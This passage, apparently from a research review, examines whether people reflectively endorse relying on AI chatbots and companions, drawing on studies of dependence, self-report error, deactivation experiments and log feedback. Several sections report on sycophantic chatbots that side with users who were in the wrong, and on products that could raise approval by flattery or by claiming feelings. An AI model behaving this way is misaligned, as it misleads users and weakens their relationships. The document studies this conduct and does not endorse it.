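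People who have never used a companion may therefore reject it partly because they wrongly predict its effects. The non-users Guingrich and Graziano surveyed expected a relationship with Replika to be harmful, and some might have changed their minds after trying it. A lack of information can lower people's approval as well as raise it, so reflection wouldn't necessarily turn users against their reliance.

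These experiments compared predictions with how people said they felt afterwards, over periods of no more than a week. A user could be too pessimistic about how she will feel after an evening and still be too optimistic about the next two years.

### Liking, wanting and saying goodbye

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues measured how people felt during a conversation and right after it, and how they were doing at the end of the month. The researchers assigned participants to chatbots of different warmth and chose at random whether each person would discuss emotional and personal matters or debate British policy. In a parallel study, they had 1,506 people complete one session with a chatbot and answer further questions about a month later.

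On average, people liked the warmer chatbots less as the month went on but grew sadder about ending their conversations, which Kirk and colleagues took as a sign of wanting. The researchers also estimated a trend in liking and wanting for each person:

| Liking over the month | Wanting over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
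| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

Liking and wanting rose or fell together in about 63 percent of people. Another 23 percent wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which fits what the researchers call a dependency profile. The profile is broad and doesn't measure how dependent someone is, because the researchers sorted people by the direction of each trend, however slight. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, so someone who had grown a little bored and then felt briefly sad at the end could also fit the profile.

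Warmer chatbots made the profile more common, by about one additional person in every 23. Combining that figure with the researchers' odds ratio implies that roughly 21 percent of people with colder chatbots fit the profile, compared with 25 percent of people with warmer ones. Most of the people who fit it would therefore probably have done so with a cold chatbot too. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and people who debated policy with a cold one, at one additional person in every 11.

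The researchers compared what participants said about their attachment with what they did. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. Forty-four percent did so. They rated their sadness at 65.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 35.9 among those who left at once, so participants' reports agreed with their behaviour. Some people probably said goodbye only out of politeness, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session.

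People's immediate feelings were a worse guide to their later well-being. They felt slightly better after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one (by 2.5 points out of 100), but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to their emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being) or their social health (loneliness and social contact).

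People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot relied on it more than people who debated policy, by 8.6 points, but found it less helpful, by 4.3 points. They also ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations). Their judgment that the chatbot was less helpful therefore agreed with the outcome, despite their greater reliance on it.

Part of that difference comes from how the researchers measured reliance. They asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. A conversation about a bad marriage gives people more reason to do these things than a debate about taxes. People may also mean something different by "helpful" in the two cases.

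It is unclear whether the personal conversations did harm. People who had them reported about the same well-being at the end as people in the parallel study who had only one session, while people who debated policy reported somewhat better well-being. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the printed estimate (0.09) is almost at the bottom of its confidence interval (0.08 to 0.25), and participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

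### People prefer a chatbot that takes their side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 11 language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. On Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

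The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read an AI's verdict on it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

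| After discussing a real conflict | Agreeable chatbot, compared with the disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rating of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in its competence | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morals | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it for similar questions | 13% higher |

So people preferred the chatbot that made them less inclined to repair a relationship. In the version published in *Science*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) again found that a single interaction with an agreeable chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility.

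The live experiment doesn't show that the agreeable chatbot was wrong. Participants brought their own conflicts, and no one else knew what had happened. Some may have been in the right, and the disapproving chatbot may have talked them into apologies they didn't owe. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much people liked agreement and how much they disliked being told they had behaved badly.

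The word "dependence" in the paper's title is stronger than its measures support. After participants had one conversation with the chatbot, Cheng and colleagues asked them about trust and whether they would use it again, but did not give them a dependence questionnaire.

### How a product can raise its own approval

Companies often train chatbots on users' ratings of single conversations. If people rate agreement more highly, this training will tend to make the chatbot agree more. Users will then trust it more and be more willing to ask it their next question. That question may be about their own chatbot use, as it was for some of Elon University's respondents.

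Suppose Joan asks her app whether using it for three hours a night is too much, and it replies that everyone needs a way to unwind. Reassured, she tells a researcher the next week that she approves of her reliance. The researcher counts her approval in the app's favour, although the app's reply helped to produce it. An app trained to be a little more agreeable might have scored higher without doing Joan any more good.

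A chatbot may also raise approval by changing what people believe about it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a warm chatbot for a month, rather than a cold one, raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points out of 100, and their sense that it seems conscious by 11 points. People did not rate the warm chatbots as more helpful. If believing that AI is conscious makes people think better of their reliance, as it may have done for Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users, a company could win approval by having its chatbot talk as though it had feelings.

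Warmer models may also agree with users more. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model on standard measures of sycophancy, its average score rose from 36.9 percent at the coldest setting to 88.6 percent at the warmest. The trial participants only encountered settings between these two extremes.

There are limits to how far a company can push this. Participants in the trial preferred a moderately warm chatbot to the warmest one. Cheng and colleagues also mention a public backlash against a GPT-4o update for being "overly sycophantic", so users sometimes notice flattery and object to it. No one in these experiments said whether they endorsed relying on a chatbot, so the effect on endorsement is an inference from the effects on trust, preference and belief.

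Approval can still have value when a product has influenced it. A good piano teacher also changes what her pupils think of practising. But her pupils know that she wants them to practise, whereas Joan may not know that her app tends to agree with its users. In the experiments on sycophancy, people described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can recognise the flattery, but they collected all their ratings before telling participants which version they had used.

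## What can self-reports establish, and what would test endorsement directly?

Joan's chat logs would show how long she talks to her app, but only Joan can say whether she is glad to spend her evenings that way. She is also the best source on what she values, what distresses her and whether she wants to change. Researchers can look for signs of these things in her behaviour, such as deleting and reinstalling the app, but they would have to guess what it means.

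If a user sincerely says that she approves of her reliance, it is hard for anyone to correct her. But she could be wrong about how long she uses the app each night, whether it helps her sleep, or what her reasons are. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people often mentioned quality and personalisation when they discussed AI help with emails, but neither predicted which emails they wanted help with. A survey can establish that people approve of their reliance without establishing why. The reasons matter for reflective endorsement because approval based on a false belief may not survive correction.

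### How answers go wrong

People are bad at estimating how much they use their devices. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that compared self-reports with logs, mostly of phone and social media use. The correlation between the two was only 0.38. The average report came within 5 percent of the logged average in just three of 49 comparisons. The other 46 were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so researchers can't correct self-reports by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Scores on questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25. A high score is therefore poor evidence that someone spends long hours online.

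The closest equivalent studies of chatbots cover what people use them for, rather than how long they use them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people how they used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions, then analysed their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54 percent did when given the task.

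Random recall errors make real correlations look weaker. Suppose the correlation between people's logged hours and their disapproval of their own reliance is 0.30. If reported hours correlate with logged hours at 0.38 and the errors are random, reported hours would correlate with disapproval at only about 0.11 (0.30 × 0.38). A researcher might then conclude that hours of use have little to do with disapproval.

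But the errors may not be random. Parry and colleagues cite research in which how accurately people reported their media use depended on how much they used it and on their well-being. A survey will exaggerate the connection between hours of chatbot use and disapproval if people who feel bad about their use overestimate it, and hide the connection if they underestimate it.

Stigma probably makes reliance and approval look less common than they are. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers' use. The students put their peers' use 30 points higher than their own. KQED points out that they may have under-reported their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both.

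Students who hide their use may have good reason to. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants treated people worse the more those people had actually used a language model. Participants also treated people who said they hadn't used one somewhat worse than people whose record showed they hadn't, perhaps because they doubted the claim. Someone with an AI boyfriend probably has more to fear than someone who used a chatbot for an essay, and may tell an interviewer that the relationship is a bit silly while privately being glad of it. Milton and colleagues used an anonymous questionnaire to reduce this pressure on the young people they surveyed.

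Defensiveness has the opposite effect, leading users to overstate their approval. A man who has spent his evenings on a companion app for two years may not want to conclude that he wasted them, so he may say he approves of his use. Stigma can make this worse, because people often defend a habit more firmly when outsiders mock it.

Some people also give the answer they think a researcher wants, so the direction of the error depends on the study. Describing a survey as research on AI addiction encourages people to express regret, while describing it as research on the benefits of companionship encourages them to express gratitude. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit the pressure towards regret by asking participants only about the benefits of their AI use and never suggesting harms.

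Finally, correlations can be too large when a single questionnaire measures both the supposed cause and effect. Someone who fills it in on a miserable day may give gloomier answers about both her chatbot use and her loneliness. If mood on the day accounts for a fifth of the variation in each score, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.20 even if they are otherwise unrelated. That is about twice the correlation that Liu and colleagues found between session length and loneliness. Researchers can reduce this problem by taking one measure from logs, or by asking about the two on different days.

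### Who remains to be surveyed

Even accurate answers can mislead if they come from only some of the people who tried a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion app and 600 quit within a year. A survey of current users would then reach only the other 400.

| Group | People | Share who approve of their reliance | Number who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Still using the app | 400 | 80% | 320 |
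| Everyone who started | 1,000 | 44% | 440 |

A survey of current users would find that 80 percent approve, and a survey of people who quit would find that 20 percent do. Both would be correct about the people they asked. But someone who is considering the app and wants to know how people like her usually come to feel about it needs the figure for current and former users together, which is 44 percent.

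Approval among current users can also rise without anyone changing their mind. In the example, 80 of the 400 remaining users disapprove of their reliance. If all 80 quit the following month, the company could report that approval had risen from 80 to 100 percent, although the share of all 1,000 people who approve would still be 44 percent.

Maples and colleagues surveyed students who had all used Replika for more than a month, and Zhang and colleagues required more than a month on Character.AI. Both surveys therefore missed people who quit after a week, whether they hated the app or left happy because they had got what they needed. We don't know how many people were in each group, so the surveys could overstate or understate approval among everyone who started.

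The remedy is to recruit people when they install the app and keep surveying them after they leave. Some will stop replying, but researchers can calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose 1,000 people install the app and 600 later quit. Of the 400 who still use it, 320 approve of their reliance. Researchers reach only 300 of those who quit, and 60 of them approve, which brings the total to 380. If none of the 300 missing people approve, the figure for everyone is 38 percent, and if they all do, it is 68 percent. Reporting that wide range is more honest than reporting only the 80 percent approval among current users.

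The people who quit are also judging their use in retrospect, and may see it differently than they did at the time. A woman who left because she met someone might look back on her app with fondness or embarrassment, whatever she felt while using it. If researchers had asked her from the start, they could compare her earlier and later views.

### Approval when the alternatives are poor

A lonely person may approve of relying on a chatbot because he has little else. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preference" for cases like the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's desires have shrunk to fit what he can get, without his choosing or noticing it. In the same way, a man whose friends have stopped replying may come to think that people are tiring and his chatbot is better company.

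Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberately learning to want what one can have, and from preferences that people form through experience of both options. He thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change. So if the man's friends started ringing again and he soon lost interest in the chatbot, his earlier approval was probably adaptive. If he had close friends and a chatbot for a year and still preferred the chatbot, his preference would be much harder to dismiss as adaptive.

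An obvious objection is that it's paternalistic to override someone's approval of a chatbot because she is lonely. She knows her own life better than a researcher does, and a chatbot may be the best company available to her late at night. The disabled woman whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed valued Replika but still preferred human relationships in general. She had reasonably judged what was worth having in her circumstances, without persuading herself that what she lacked was not worth wanting.

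The philosopher Serene Khader takes both points seriously. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that people who adapt to deprivation do not generally lack autonomy, and that many are making sensible bargains in bad conditions. She worries only about preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions hostile to it, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. Even then, she thinks outsiders should work with the person to improve those conditions rather than simply overrule her.

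On this view, a lonely user's approval of her reliance counts as her own. But it doesn't show that her situation is acceptable, and a company shouldn't use it as evidence that she needs nothing more than its app. Taking the app away wouldn't improve her alternatives. Researchers can respect her answer and also ask what she would want if she had other people to turn to.

Circumstances can also produce disapproval. A teenager whose classmates all mock AI companions may come to despise his own, but might have a higher opinion of it at a kinder school. If researchers discount only the approval that circumstances have shaped, their results will be biased towards finding regret.

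### Asking before, during and after a break

People who have never stopped using a chatbot may not know what they gain or lose by using it. Economists have tested this for social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants spent more time socialising with family and friends and watching television alone. They reported higher well-being, knew less about the news, and used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

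The researchers also measured how much money people would need to give up Facebook. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, this amount fell by 14 percent after the break. Living without Facebook had made people value it less, although they still valued it a good deal. A price isn't the same as endorsement, but asking people before and after a break would work just as well for measuring approval.

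Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Their 625 American participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to stop using them for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. The one-day break was meant to make the second group less likely to guess what the researchers expected. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

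Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Of their answers about how their social lives had changed during the break, about 42 percent described an improvement and about 42 percent described little or no change. Some people had asked friends or relatives for help they would usually have sought from AI.

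These results don't necessarily apply to people who depend on a companion app. More than 84 percent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Someone who relies on Replika for company might become lonelier without it.

The follow-up also shows why researchers should check self-reports against logs. The 14-day group reported spending much less time with AI than the one-day group reported. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. Some participants may have reported the change they wanted to make, or thought they ought to have made. The mismatch could also arise because the records cover only ChatGPT and not everyone shared them.

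Zhao and colleagues report effects on loneliness, well-being, social life and work, but not on whether people approved of their reliance. That question would have fitted easily into a study that already surveyed people before, during and after the break. Each answer would add something:

- Before the break, it would show what people think while the habit is running as usual.
- In the first few days, it would be mixed up with the inconvenience or distress of stopping.
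- At the end, people would know what two weeks without the chatbot are like.
- Some weeks after access returned, they could compare both ways of living, and the novelty of the break would have worn off.

If a user approved of her reliance every time she was asked, that would be good evidence that she endorses it on reflection. If she approved before the break but disapproved at the end of it, she might have learned something about her reliance, though she might also change her mind again once she had the chatbot back.

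Interviews would help to explain such changes. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users in South Korea kept diaries while they went without chatbots for four working days. All of them normally used a chatbot at least six to ten times a day, and most used one more often. They found the break frustrating, but several felt that their work was more their own. One student said that she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. She didn't much want to learn how, either, because "ChatGPT helps me so well anyway." She seems to understand her reliance and accept it. Others felt they had little choice, because everyone around them used chatbots and they would fall behind if they stopped. They might have approved of using a chatbot at work but disapproved of working somewhere that required it.

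Paying people to stop using a companion creates its own selection bias, because those who wouldn't give it up for $40 a week never enter the experiment. They may include both the most contented users and the most compulsive. Researchers could offer different amounts to different people, and also ask those who refuse whether they approve of their reliance. They should also be careful about whom they ask to stop, since two weeks without Replika could be dangerous for someone who says it has kept her from suicide.

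### Letting users set their own limits

Another test is to offer people a way to restrict themselves and see whether they take it. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that did this with American adults who used social media on their phones. The experiment was designed to separate two features of addiction, habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes people use it more later. A self-control problem means that people intend to cut down but fail to when the time comes.

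The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes the design, which had 1,933 participants and ran in periods of three weeks:

1. Some participants received a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their social media use during one period. If their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, that would suggest a habit had weakened.
2. The researchers told participants a full period in advance whether they would get the bonus. Anyone who understood that the habit feeds itself would have a reason to start cutting down early.
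3. Some participants got a phone function that let them set a daily time limit for each app. They usually couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody who was content with their use, and confident of keeping to it, would have much reason to set a strict one.

The bonus had lasting effects, and the limits substantially reduced use. People seemed to pay little attention to how habits form, and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Using an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that these problems caused 31 percent of social media use, meaning time that people would not have spent if they had acted as they had earlier wanted to.

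This comes close to Frankfurt's distinction, because a person who sets a limit at breakfast on what she can do at midnight has a view about which of her desires she should act on. If Joan could set such a limit and chose one hour, we would have good reason to think she doesn't endorse the other two hours.

Uptake needs careful interpretation, though. Someone might set a limit because a researcher just offered it, or decline it because she wrongly believes she can stop whenever she likes. A limit also concerns only the amount of use, so it can't show whether someone objects to the reliance itself. And people may abandon a limit because it is easy to get around. According to *SwitchTube* (2026), tools for digital self-control generally reduce screen time more when they are stricter. A study of chatbots should therefore record separately who sets a limit, how strict it is, and who keeps or removes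 it, and ask people why. It should also offer limits on particular uses, so a student could block romantic role-play on school nights but keep help with chemistry.

### Showing users their own logs

Users can't reflect on relevant facts that they don't know. Cheng and colleagues gave people some of those facts by analysing their chat histories. The 52 participants regularly discussed personal matters with ChatGPT or Claude, and each had already had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot. The study did not select them for long hours of use.

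Participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool that used a language model to sort their messages. It distinguished between asking the chatbot to interpret, judge, decide or write something for them and asking for help working it out themselves. "Should I break up with him?" would be the first kind, and "What should I consider before I break up with him?" the second. Participants then saw charts of their chatbot use over time, with examples from their own messages.

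Almost everyone accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One person had not realised that two-thirds of their requests were for the chatbot to tell them what to think or do. Another "felt a little gross". Afterwards, the researchers asked how participants' AI use compared with the amount they would ideally want:

| Answer after seeing their own logs | Participants |
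|---|---|
| About the right amount | 25 |
| More than they want | 23 |
| Less than they want | 4 |

When asked for one change they would make, 19 people said they would rely less on the chatbot to interpret or decide things for them. Seven wanted to expand their use of AI, and six did not intend to change.

This is among the most direct evidence on how people judge their reliance once they have seen relevant facts. About half were content with the amount they used AI, and nearly as many thought they used it too much. But people were asked about their ideal amount after seeing the charts, so we can't tell from those answers how many had changed their minds. The chart labels may also have influenced them, since few people would be proud of a large bar marked "Tell me what to think or do", even if they had good reasons for asking. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified for the study completed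 it, and those who least wanted to look at their chat history may have been less likely to finish.

People can be surprised by how much they use something without disapproving of it. *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (2025) reports that one person felt an "initial shock" at their screen time, then realised it made sense after going back over their day. Chatbot users might react the same way, so researchers should ask whether they approve of their use after showing them their logs, and again a week later. They should also ask before showing the logs, and show a comparison group something else, such as a general article about chatbots. Comparing the two groups would show how the logs themselves changed people's answers.

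### Sample questions

Researchers could add a few direct questions to any of these studies. The following would draw out judgments that the six kinds of answer can easily blur together:

1. "Overall, do you approve or disapprove of how you rely on this chatbot at the moment?" (Strongly approve, somewhat approve, somewhat disapprove, strongly disapprove, or I haven't formed a view.)
2. "If you could change how you rely on it without any effort or discomfort, what would you do?" (Keep it as it is, use it less, use it more, use it for different things, or stop completely.) "Why?"
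3. "Suppose there were people you could talk to whenever you wanted. Would you still want to rely on the chatbot as you do now?" (Yes, yes but less, no, or not sure.)
4. For people who have quit, cut down or lost access: "Looking back, are you glad that you relied on it as you did?" (Yes, only for part of that time, no, or not sure.) "Did you think so then?"

The first question lets people say they have no view, so that researchers don't push someone like Frankfurt's wanton into inventing one. The second removes the effort of quitting, because some people would otherwise say they want to continue when they only dread stopping. The third is for people with few alternatives. A lonely user can consistently answer "approve" to the first question and "no" to the third, because the two questions are about different circumstances.

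Researchers should put the first question near the start, before any questions about loneliness, harm or addiction, because those could influence the answer. They should also avoid the word "dependence", which people understand in different ways.

To answer the third question, people have to imagine a life that some of them haven't had for years, and they may imagine it badly. A researcher could test their answers by providing some of the company they were imagining. In the experiment with first-semester students, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day. Lonely chatbot users could be paired with someone in the same way for a month, while keeping access to the chatbot, and then answer the first question again.
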